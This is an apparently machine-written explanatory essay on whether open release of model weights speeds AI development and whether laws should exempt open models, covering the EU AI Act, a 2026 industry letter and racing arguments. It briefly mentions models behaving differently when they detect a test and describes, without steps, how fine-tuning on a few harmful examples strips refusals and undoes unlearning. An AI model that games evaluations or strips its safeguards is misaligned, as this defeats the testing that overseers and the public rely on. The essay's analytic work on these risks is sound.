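# Whether open release of AI model weights speeds up AI development, and what that means for exemptions from AI regulation

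## What open release means and what the argument about it claims

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, storing the parameters on private servers and selling access through apps and programming interfaces. Supporters of open release say it speeds up AI development, and many conclude that the law should exempt open models from some duties that comparable closed models must meet. The European Union's AI Act already contains such an exemption. Whether these exemptions are wise depends a good deal on what "speeds up" means, and people on both sides use the phrase in different senses.

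### Weights and what their holder can do

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and they hold much of what the model has learned, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) put the published files at 1.56 terabytes. Producing the weights of a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Copying them costs almost nothing, and this difference in cost accounts for most of the appeal of open release and most of the worry about it.

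When someone sends text to a closed service, the developer can see the request, filter the answer and close the account. Someone who holds the weights can use the model without the developer's cooperation. A hospital or a bank can run it on its own computers and keep its records in the building. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change or specialise its behaviour. This takes far less money and skill than training from scratch. Harvey, an American company that makes AI for lawyers, fine-tuned Kimi K3 for about two months in some 1,750 simulated legal work settings, according to *中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (Wu, 2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua. By Harvey's figures, the resulting model, Tenet, fully completed nearly twice as many broad legal tasks as the original K3.

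The same technique can remove safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who holds the weights can train those refusals away. Users of closed models have less power to do this, but they can word a request to trick the model or, where the developer allows it, fine-tune the model through the developer's interface. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, concedes both points but finds that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall. A worst-case assessment of an open-weight model therefore has to cover what the model can do after someone has fine-tuned it with bad intent, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

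Finally, the holder can pass copies on, so nobody can undo a release. Meta released the first Llama to approved researchers only in early 2023, but the weights soon leaked online. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite the case as proof that restrictions on who may have the weights are hard to enforce. The French company Mistral published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls. Hosting sites can delete their own copies, but this deters few people other than casual users. If a flaw turns up, the developer of a closed model can fix it for every user at once, while the developer of an open one can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Developers of open models therefore have to build in safeguards before release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi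 K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot cut hacking data before it published that model's weights.

Someone who has a model's weights may not be able to run them. K3 is too large for almost anyone to run at home, so most people who want it rent it from a hosting company. Willison counted seven providers offering it on the day the weights came out. These hosts know which models their customers run, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. Private use of the largest open models is therefore realistic mainly for organisations with powerful hardware.

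### Degrees of openness

Publishing weights is one of several ways to release a model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels: fully closed, staged release to gradually wider groups, hosted access through an app, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Google's Flamingo was fully closed, so outsiders could not use it. Customers of OpenAI's GPT-5 can fine-tune it through the company's interface without seeing the weights. Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 are downloadable. The BigScience project also released the data and code for its model BLOOM, though under a licence that restricts some uses. Because of this range of options, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy.

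That description is fair, but the step from interface to download differs in kind from the others because the developer permanently loses control of the model. Kapoor and colleagues draw the line there for the same reason. What a developer publishes beyond the weights matters more for science. A researcher with the weights can study how a model behaves and what happens inside it, but needs the training data to learn how a bias in that data produced a bias in the model.

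By any definition, an open-source model comes under a licence that allows free use, study, modification and sharing, but people dispute how much the developer must publish besides the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, so weights alone don't qualify. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) says that in AI "open source" mostly means open weights. The choice of definition matters legally because a statute that exempts "open-source models" covers a handful of research projects under the Initiative's definition and much of the Chinese AI industry under the looser one.

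A licence sets terms for using a model's weights, but it can't physically stop someone who has downloaded them from breaking those terms. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Mistral's licence for its coding model Devstral 2 gives no rights to a company with monthly revenue above $20 million. Both models' weights are nonetheless available on a public website. Such terms constrain firms with assets and lawyers, but a criminal can ignore them. Their legal footing is also uncertain. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, from the analyst firm RedMonk, notes that no settled law says copyright covers weights. A model can therefore be beyond its developer's control while failing every definition of open source, and a rule based on the licence will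 not reliably identify the models whose developers have given up control.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Researchers routinely published model weights through most of the 2010s. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the full model, citing fears of spam and offensive output. It released smaller versions in stages and published the largest nine months after the announcement. OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3, the next model, and other companies also began withholding weights as commercial prospects grew.

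Meta's Llama made open weights popular again in 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Within weeks, the chipmaker NVIDIA had briefly lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value. That August, OpenAI published its first open weights since GPT-2. Willison judged that the best open-weight models by then came from Chinese laboratories.

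The Chinese models then grew very large. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a trillion parameters in July 2025. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a year later, had 2.8 trillion and placed third on the tests of the evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba followed with the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8. White House officials suggested banning American companies from using Chinese models, and a large part of the American technology industry signed a letter defending open weights. Meta, however, had kept its new Muse Spark closed. The latest large release came in November 2026, when Moonshot put the weights of K3.1 Pro on the hosting site Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

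### Three meanings of acceleration

The State of AI quotes a post in which NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted that letter and wrote that open models "accelerate innovation and diffusion". The phrase combines claims that need separate evidence. One is that open release speeds up the advance of the frontier, the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given time. Another is that it speeds up diffusion, the spread of an existing capability to more people, firms and countries. A third claim is that open release helps developers behind the frontier catch up.

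An invented case shows how much these can differ. Three developers each gain 10 points a year on some scale of capability. Alder, whose model is closed, leads the field at 100 points. Birch is at 80, so it stays two years behind Alder, and Cedar is at 60. Fifty of a thousand hospitals use AI. Birch then publishes its weights.

Suppose three hundred more hospitals, which could never send patient records to an outside company, install Birch's model on their own machines, while the three developers go on as before. Diffusion has sped up greatly, but the frontier and the distance between the developers have not changed.

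Or suppose the model is too big for hospitals to run, so they do nothing with it. Cedar, a follower, catches up by starting from Birch's weights, going from 60 to 80 in a few months, but for now it keeps the result in its laboratory. Alder still gains 10 points a year, and nobody outside Cedar can use anything new.

Or suppose Cedar has no chips to spare. Alder's engineers study Birch's published design, find a way to handle long documents with less computation, and build it into their next closed model. Alder now gains 15 points a year. The frontier moves faster, Birch and Cedar fall further behind, and the same fifty hospitals use AI.

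A single release can do several of these things at once, so people are tempted to treat evidence of one as evidence of the others. When the American company behind the code editor Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, it saved the cost of developing a base model. This is good evidence that the release helped a follower, but on its own it doesn't show whether the release sped up progress at the frontier.

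The usual measure of catching up is the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months since January 2026. Epoch measures capability on a common scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which uses many test results to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so that models can be compared even if nobody ran them on the same tests. A shrinking lag does not show that the frontier is advancing faster. If Alder's gains dropped to 5 points a year, for example, Birch would close in on it even if nobody published anything.

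Followers can also catch up without open weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distil their own models, as Google does when it makes its small Gemma models from Gemini. Because distillation needs only outputs, a rival can also distil a closed model through its public interface. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in a July 2026 company statement that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. If he is right, some of the narrowing of the gap between open and closed models owes little to openness, because the follower publishes its weights after catching up through distillation.

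### The exemption argument

Spelled out, the argument from acceleration to exemption has four premises:

1. Openness speeds progress.
2. The progress it speeds is on balance good.
3. The legal duty in question would deter openness.
4. The duty buys less safety than it costs.

If all four hold, the law should excuse open models from the duty. The argument fails if any one of them is false or if "progress" changes meaning along the way. For example, evidence that hospitals adopt AI sooner does not support a conclusion about the frontier. Someone already alarmed by the frontier's pace may welcome wider use of existing models but regret anything that speeds up the next ones.

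The premise about deterrence is a claim about developers' motives. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that a company like Moonshot, which is short of chips, gains from publishing weights because other firms then run the model on hardware they have already paid for. A reporting duty with a modest cost might not outweigh that benefit. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a developer chooses how open to be and pays a regulatory cost if it falls short of the legal threshold for openness. In this model, a developer that can charge well for access to a strong product may keep it closed and pay the regulatory cost, so an exemption changes only some release decisions.

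The last premise requires weighing the duty's benefits against its drawbacks, which people seldom do. If ten open models would appear in a year without the duty and nine with it, the drawbacks are the lost benefits of one release and the expense of compliance for the other nine. The benefit is whatever safety the duty adds to those nine. If the tenth developer held back because testing had found something dangerous, the missing release also counts as a benefit. The size of the safety benefit depends on marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools.

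Advocates of exemption accept all four premises. Much of their material comes from the industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 companies and organisations as signatories by August. The signatories appeal to wider access, competition and customers' control over their own systems, and warn against "premature restrictions". They also grant that developers cannot control weights once they are released. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) states the deterrence premise most plainly, warning that rules penalising open-weight systems would give other countries the lead in open models.

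Critics who worry about misuse can agree that openness speeds diffusion, since that is their objection. They deny that diffusion is good once the capability is dangerous, and that the burdens of a safety duty outweigh its benefits. Many can even accept that such a duty deters open release, because they think it should keep dangerous models unpublished.

A third camp would base legal duties on how capable a model is rather than on whether its weights are open. Amodei agrees with the letter's signatories that open weights expand access and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and welcomes proposals that would exempt weaker ones entirely. The EU's AI Act draws a similar line by placing extra safety duties on systemic-risk models,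 its category for the most capable general-purpose models. This camp accepts that a duty's burden outweighs its benefit only for weak models, whether open or closed.

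## The case that openness speeds progress and should be exempt

The industry letter of July 24, 2026, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", is the most widely supported statement of the case for openness. The signatories wanted to prevent American limits on Chinese open-weight models, and they argue that open weights benefit the economy and security. Most arguments for exempting open developers from particular legal duties come from other sources, chiefly a 2023 campaign over the EU's AI Act.

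### The July 2026 letter, claim by claim

The text on Microsoft's website begins with the 1980s, when a few programmers disputed the belief that software would advance only if companies guarded their code. Their movement's software now supports most of the internet, and the US military relies on it. The signatories think the movement's most important contribution was a shared foundation of knowledge on which later engineers and founders built companies. They want open weights to do the same for AI, so that a start-up or a university can start with an advanced model and focus on what is new.

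Open weights also lower costs, because an organisation that starts from them need not train a model from scratch or pay frontier prices for every task. It can run small, specialised models for routine work and keep expensive ones for hard problems. Market figures are consistent with this. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), drawing on a report by Mozilla, puts open models at 20% of usage, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models process), but only 4% of revenue. If both shares describe the same market, open models earn about a sixth as much per token as closed ones. Part of that gap may come from easier tasks or weaker models. The saving to users still looks large, but the developers who pay for training may struggle to keep doing so.

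The claim about competition has a clear mechanism, since many companies can host the same open model and have to compete on price. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes cloud giants and specialist hosts selling the same Chinese models and pushing prices toward the cost of computing. The signatories expect rivalry to spread to chips, cloud services and applications, and to spur innovation. This is the closest they come to a claim about the frontier, since a closed developer with a cheap rival has a reason to improve its next model sooner. They offer no evidence that this happens, and losing revenue to that rival could also leave the closed developer with less to spend on research. Most of the letter is about diffusion, and the signatories write that America's leadership will depend on whether AI spreads into every sector, not on a single frontier model.

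Customer control is perhaps the advocates' strongest point. A company that uses open weights keeps its data in-house and owns whatever it adds by fine-tuning. According to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026. Businesses that had built on them had no copy to fall back on, whereas a hospital with downloaded weights would have had one. The hospital would still have no control over the next version. The developer may stop publishing or tighten its licence, and *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that an organisation whose plans depend on fine-tuning successive releases could then reach a "dead end".

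On security, the signatories concede "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to simulate attacks and find weaknesses. They also argue that closed models can leak or fail too, and that if only a few companies hold the strongest models, each company becomes a single point of failure. With open weights, many teams can search for flaws independently. Anthropic's Dario Amodei doubts that wide access favours defenders. A bank can test its own network with a closed model if the provider permits it. Defenders need open weights mainly where the provider refuses security work, where data cannot leave the premises, or where researchers have to examine the model's internal workings. These needs are real, but attackers receive the same weights and can remove the model's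 refusals, and the signatories do not try to weigh the benefit to defenders against the benefit to attackers.

The signatories end by asking policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They also want narrowly drawn laws against unlawful copying of closed models, without sweeping limits on distillation.

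### Who signed, and what they stood to gain

Twenty-five companies and organisations signed the launch version of the letter, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories a day later, including OpenAI. By July 27 there were 77, including Google and SpaceX, according to PPC Land. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on August 2, and Microsoft reported more than 270 the next day. Anthropic never signed. The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration* reported that nearly 200 start-ups had made a similar plea in letters of their own, asking for targeted safeguards instead of a ban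 on Chinese models.

Many signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Forlini notes that its biggest customers among closed-model companies are trying to depend on it less, so users of open models could become its main market. Replit, which builds a coding product on other companies' models, would welcome what its president called "some price pressure". Mistral develops open models, Hugging Face hosts them, and Together AI and Fireworks rent them out. OpenAI's decision to sign is harder to explain, because it sells closed models and stood to gain if Washington shut out Chinese competitors. Forlini guesses that it feared government control over which models companies may offer, after having to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol.

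These interests do not refute the arguments, and closed developers have interests of their own, but they do affect how much the long list of signatories proves. Companies that build products on open models can speak reliably about what those models save them. They are less reliable on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, because many victims of an attack would be other people. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell cybersecurity, so their views on that question deserve more attention than those of DoorDash or Spotify, though all four signed the same text.

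### How far the comparison with software holds

The history in the letter supports open weights only to the extent that weights behave like source code. Developers do reuse weights as they reuse code. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a 2025 study, traces which models descend from which among the 1.86 million on Hugging Face. In one of the study's family trees, a base model from IBM has 146 derivatives, many of them by open-source developers.

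Open model weights are harder to inspect than the source code of ordinary software. A programmer can read source code to see why a program fails and fix it, but nobody can read a trillion numbers that way. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* points out that the "source" of a model can mean either the code that runs it or the code that trained it. A developer can publish either one while withholding the weights and the data. Researchers who have the weights can study the computation inside the model as well as its outputs. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, call open weights "only the finished artifact" and go too far in arguing that outsiders can only observe a model's outputs. But without the training code and data, researchers cannot rebuild the model from scratch, a limit that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also stresses.

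Open-source software and open-weight models differ most in who can improve the shared version. Someone with an ordinary computer can fix a bug in an open-source program, and if the maintainers accept the fix, every later user benefits. An outsider who improves Kimi K3 by fine-tuning it improves only that copy and whatever other people make from it. The base model gets better only when Moonshot trains a new one. Tan and colleagues argue that the open-source cycle of use, modification and redistribution breaks down for large models because training one takes thousands of processors for weeks or months. Companies also keep private the user feedback that makes a model useful. Running a large model is expensive too, whereas hosting a software library costs little.

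A few developers' choices affect many users. About 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads there, according to figures cited by the Open Source Initiative. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares open-weight models to proprietary desktop software, and compares models to open-source software only if their data and code are also public. This somewhat understates how much users can change open-weight models. People who buy a desktop program usually have no practical way to change how it works, while fine-tuning can turn a general model into a legal assistant.

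Some AI projects fit the older pattern. Tan and colleagues describe volunteers and non-profit groups that published data, code and weights together. In image recognition and image generation, some of their models matched or beat similar closed ones when they came out. The groups often trained on public supercomputers. Open-source code such as PyTorch, a library for building and training models, has also made advanced tools available to almost any researcher. The argument from history is therefore stronger for open code, data and methods than for weights on their own, which the signatories want the government to leave alone.

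### From opposing restrictions to claiming an exemption

Someone could accept every claim in the letter and still want open models to carry the same duties as closed ones. For example, Congress could require a cybersecurity test for every model above some level of capability. Developers could still publish the weights of models that passed, and such a law would not plainly conflict with any of the letter's requests. An opponent of precautionary testing could quote the signatories' support for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but the signatories never ask for open models to skip a test that closed models must take. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to stop the government from banning or limiting open models. The Manhattan Institute's plan promotes open models without exempting them. Leading American laboratories would get legal permission to cooperate on security, and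 in return would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation.

To justify an exemption, advocates have to argue that openness is valuable and also show that the duty in question fits open developers worse than closed ones.

Some people go beyond the letter. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, charged that Anthropic's alternatives to a ban, including mandatory safety tests, would ban everything that makes open models good. The White House went further in practice by leaving open models out of its voluntary review of advanced models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, says the exclusion covers models made by US companies. The most careful reasoning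 for an exemption dates from 2023.

### The compliance burden and the 2023 campaign in Europe

The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act regulated an open model only if someone built it into a high-risk system. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version with duties for all "foundation models", then the usual term for large general-purpose models. Its exemption for open-source components appeared not to cover these models. GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future replied in July with a joint position paper. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* raised the concern that the Act might treat open projects early in the supply chain as if they were commercial products.

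The joint paper *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, posted on EleutherAI's site, goes through the duties one at a time. A quality management system assumes a finished product and staff who know both the law and the technology, and a volunteer project has neither. Independent auditors cost money. Only the owner of a computing cluster can accurately record what a training run consumed, and open projects usually borrow or rent their clusters. The Parliament also wanted developers to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI had spent nearly three years as a volunteer group with no legal existence, so it was unclear who would have kept the files.

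EleutherAI had released Pythia, a suite of small models with copies saved at many points during training, so that researchers could study how models learn. It calculated that the Parliament's text would count more than 5,000 variations and partly trained copies as separate models, each needing its own documentation, testing and reporting. A commercial laboratory that publishes one finished model would have faced a fraction of that work, even though it reveals less.

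This is a good argument against those particular duties, but a less convincing one for exempting all open models, because it depends on a developer's money, staff and purpose. A closed start-up with four employees would struggle to run a quality management system, while Alibaba, which releases open models, would not. The coalition described open models as primarily research artifacts, meant to be used only after someone had adapted them. That description fits Pythia but not Kimi K3, which hosting companies rented out from the first day.

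The coalition's own proposal partly followed this logic. It accepted baseline duties on transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment for every foundation model put into service or on the market. Heavier duties, including quality management and records of computing use, would apply only to models in commercial use or above a threshold set by regulators. The coalition also made a much broader request, that developing open-source components together and posting them in public repositories should not make a developer subject to the Act. It took this from pending European software laws, whose drafts protected companies as well as volunteers when they collaborated on open code and placed the duties on whoever built that code into a product. Applied to AI, the same principle would exempt a large company that posts a very powerful model and leaves others to sell it.

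### Copies beyond control and information already public

Another argument for exemption is that developers who release weights cannot perform some regulatory duties. If a law required them to monitor copies running on strangers' computers, they could comply only by not releasing the weights, so the duty would amount to a ban on open release.

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, gives an example from outside AI. California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age when the user sets up an account, and to pass an age range to apps. Apple can do that, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may have no user accounts and no contact with the people who install it. After the volunteers protested, legislators excluded anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it.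 Slater approves of this exclusion but rejects the idea that "open" should mean exempt, and argues that duties should follow what a party knows and controls.

That principle justifies exempting open developers from a duty to supervise downstream users, but gives no reason to exempt them from testing before release. Until they publish the weights, they hold the only copy, so they can test the model, record how they trained it and decide against releasing it as easily as a closed developer can.

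The last argument is that publication already serves some of the purposes of documentation duties. Outsiders with the weights can run their own evaluations without waiting for the developer's report, and the 2023 coalition pointed out that auditors often have easier access to open models than to closed ones. It cited Lensa, an app that turned personal photos into portraits but produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used the open model Stable Diffusion, and a reporter traced the behaviour to specific pictures in the model's training set. However, the reporter needed the published training data to do this, not just the weights.

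The final AI Act reflects some of this reasoning. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, explains that developers of qualifying open general-purpose models need not prepare technical documentation or written information for companies that build on the model. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, which outsiders could not work out from the weights. The exemption does not fully match the reasoning, because the documentation they may skip includes an account of how they trained and tested the model, which the weights do not reveal either. Osborne warns that a developer that charges for the model loses the exemptions, and that systemic-risk models receive no relief from the Act's duties.

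## The case that faster spread is a reason against exemption

In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, agrees with supporters of open weights that open models spread power more widely and speed up development, including his own group's safety research. But he also says that once such models have dangerous capabilities, nobody can keep them away from people who mean harm. If he is right, faster spread makes a mistaken release more harmful, because the harm spreads as quickly as the benefits. Critics of exemption conclude that open developers should face at least the same checks as closed ones.

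### Why the check has to come before release

Regulators can tolerate some mistakes with most products because they can act afterwards, for example by having a carmaker recall a car. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer recall the model, keep its safeguards in place or monitor how people use it. A closed developer that is exempt from testing may still catch some misuse later, but exempting an open developer removes the only check that affects every copy of its model.

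Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM open-weight models. An earlier framework for advanced models in general relied on three measures for moderately risky models: checking customers' identities, filtering what passes through the interface, and overseeing where people deploy the model. All three depend on the developer controlling access to the model, so Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

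The safeguards built into the weights are weak. A few harmful training examples can undo a model's refusals, and an attacker can prompt the model itself to write those examples. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has also broken the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Most people lack the skill or the hardware to do this to a large model, but Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

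According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering hazardous material out of the training data can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. A filtered model may still follow a dangerous procedure that a user finds elsewhere and pastes in. Filtering also has to happen before training begins, so a developer who discovers the problem on release day would have needed to filter the data months earlier.

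Some measures can still reduce harm after release, even from copies that nobody supervises. Hosting companies can watch their customers, firms that make DNA can screen orders, and software companies can fix the flaws that a model finds. Testing before release can give wrong results, because advanced models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test. Only a closed developer can correct a wrong result later, which is a reason to leave a wider margin of safety for open releases.

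The argument also supports only duties that can stop or change a release. It doesn't justify making a volunteer group keep its files for ten years or requiring heavy testing of every model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, and Tse and colleagues want only simple evaluations for releases well below the frontier.

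Developers often defend a release by pointing to its low marginal risk, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that small increases add up. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5%, the risk ends up 63% higher, although no single release looked alarming. An exemption based on marginal risk therefore needs a fixed baseline. If regulators compare each model only with the last one, they may never find a release that exceeds the limit.

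### A smaller lead and less room to pause

An older argument, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), is that openness would put more teams close to the front of a race to build AI far more capable than people. Developers differ in their algorithms, code, data and computing power. If they all publish their algorithms and code, only data and computing power still separate them.

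Suppose the leading team needs six months to build and test controls for its system, and can do this work only once the rest of the system is running. If it has a year's lead, it can stop to do the work and still be ahead, but if its lead is only a month, a less careful rival may overtake it. A large lead also matters if safety measures reduce performance. Bostrom imagines a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, so that only a developer with a large lead could use it and stay ahead. Having more teams near the front makes it more likely that one of them will skip the precautions, and harder for all of them to agree not to.

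Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* uses a story to argue that in a fully open field, the most careless person determines how soon advanced AI is built. Dr. Good works out the principles of advanced AI and publishes them, but waits to build it until she has finished her safety tests. Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and switches the machine on before her tests are done.

Bostrom expected openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development. His argument depends on followers catching up, so it would hold even if the frontier moved no faster. He also thought openness had benefits, since outside experts may notice dangers that a project's own staff have persuaded themselves to overlook, and developers who expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to hurry. Openness long before the dangerous stage does little harm, because the information would have spread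 by then anyway. He worried mainly about openness shortly before that stage.

Publishing weights gives away less than the openness Bostrom had in mind, which meant promptly releasing source code, algorithms and scientific insights. Rivals who download weights get a working model but not the full method for making it, and they still need chips to build a better one. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that open models are a side issue because they can't yet improve themselves, their developers lack the necessary computing power, and the closed companies' internal models are far ahead, probably by a growing distance. The post calls on governments to halt frontier development, but says this doesn't require banning open weights.

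The writer works for a company that serves open models, but people with stricter views on release also support the point. Tse and colleagues left loss of control over AI out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. For now, misuse is a better-supported reason than racing for giving developers of open and closed models the same duties.

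### A ninety-day wait with an exempt follower

The racing argument becomes more pressing if the law slows only the leader. Suppose closed laboratories must test each powerful new model for 90 days before using it to help build the next one, while open developers are exempt. Alder, the closed leader in the earlier example, is now 120 days ahead of Birch, which publishes its weights. Each company takes 180 days to build a model, but Birch can use each finished model immediately to help build the next.

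| Model | Alder finishes | Alder may use it | Birch finishes and uses it | Delay before anyone uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 0 | Day 90 | Day 120 | 90 days |
| Second | Day 270 | Day 360 | Day 300 | 30 days |
| Third | Day 540 | Day 630 | Day 480 | None |

The first wait works as intended. Alder has 90 days to look for faults, and nobody uses a model of this strength in the meantime. But the wait uses up three-quarters of Alder's lead. Alder finishes the second model only 30 days before Birch, which goes ahead without waiting while Alder still has 60 days left. Birch finishes the third model first, and from then on the rule delays only Alder. The tests may still prevent an accident at Alder, but they no longer affect when a model of each new strength is first used.

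In each round, the wait gives Alder 90 days or the rest of its lead, whichever is shorter. A longer pause is more likely to outlast the lead. If Alder had a four-month lead and stopped for Bostrom's six months, Birch would catch up while Alder still had two months of safety work to do.

These results depend on both companies building at the same speed. If Alder has more chips and needs 120 days for each model while Birch needs 210, Alder wins back 90 days every round, so it stays four months ahead and the wait still gains the full 90 days. Birch would also fall back if it learned mainly by distilling Alder's public models and the rule delayed their release too. If danielms is right that the gap is widening, the exemption does less damage than the table shows. Lawmakers would have to keep checking the gap, because an exemption that does no harm while the leader is pulling away can defeat the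 rule once the followers get closer.

Making Birch wait as well would remove the problem between these two companies. Alder's lead would stay at 120 days, and each model would go through 90 days of testing before anyone used it. But Birch would have to wait before publishing, because once the weights are out, any company with enough chips can use them to build the next model without testing anything.

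### Whether closed firms would gain too much power

Many supporters of openness worry less about a careless developer than about a few companies controlling the technology. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, arguing that if everyone has powerful AI, no small group can dominate the rest. Bostrom agreed that openness generally makes such a takeover less likely, except when the hardware is already sufficient and only one idea is missing. In that case, publishing everything else gives a small group a better chance of finding the idea first.

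*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, was the most detailed reply of its time. GPT-4 and Llama 2 were then new, and Seger and colleagues thought the models of the day were probably not capable enough to cause the most extreme harms. But they thought some models in the near future would be "too risky to open-source, at least initially". They expected some of these to become safe to publish later, as society's defences improved.

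Seger and colleagues reasoned that publishing ordinary software tends to help defenders, because someone who spots a bug can often fix it quickly. Flaws in a large model take longer to study and are harder to repair, and attackers have no reason to install the repaired version. They therefore suggested that a developer could first offer successively larger versions through an interface and watch how people misused them. If the developer had to keep adding safeguards, that would be a strong sign that it shouldn't publish the weights, since users could then remove all of those safeguards.

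On power, Seger and colleagues distinguished between letting more people build AI, use it, profit from it and govern it. Open weights help most with building, although few outsiders can afford to train a frontier model. Open weights also spread profits by adding competition, but the original developer can use outsiders' improvements in its own products for free. Open weights help least with governance, because one company decides for everybody whether to publish a model.

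Some of a model's benefits can spread without the model itself. Seger and colleagues describe a drug-discovery system that could also design poisons. A laboratory could keep the system under strict control and still make the medicines it discovers available to everyone who needs them. They also propose special access for researchers, public deliberation, and ways to redistribute the profits.

Most of those remedies need governments or the companies themselves to cooperate, while anyone can download and use an open model today. Seger and colleagues admitted that laboratories would tend to give access to outsiders who suited their interests. Someone who fears the power of a few firms has good reason to prefer open models to a promise of shared governance.

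Equal duties do not force that choice in most cases, because an open developer whose model passes the tests can still publish it. The difficult case is a model that fails. If the law only forbids publication, a closed company may go on using the same capability while the public cannot. Such a law would place no duty on Anthropic, which, as Masnick notes, has so far refused to release any open-weight models. A fair rule would also have to restrict what the closed company does with a dangerous model, including internally. Bengio does not want to leave such decisions to companies, and *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he saw Anthropic's closed Mythos model as a reason for countries to work together.

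### Stolen weights and foreign releases

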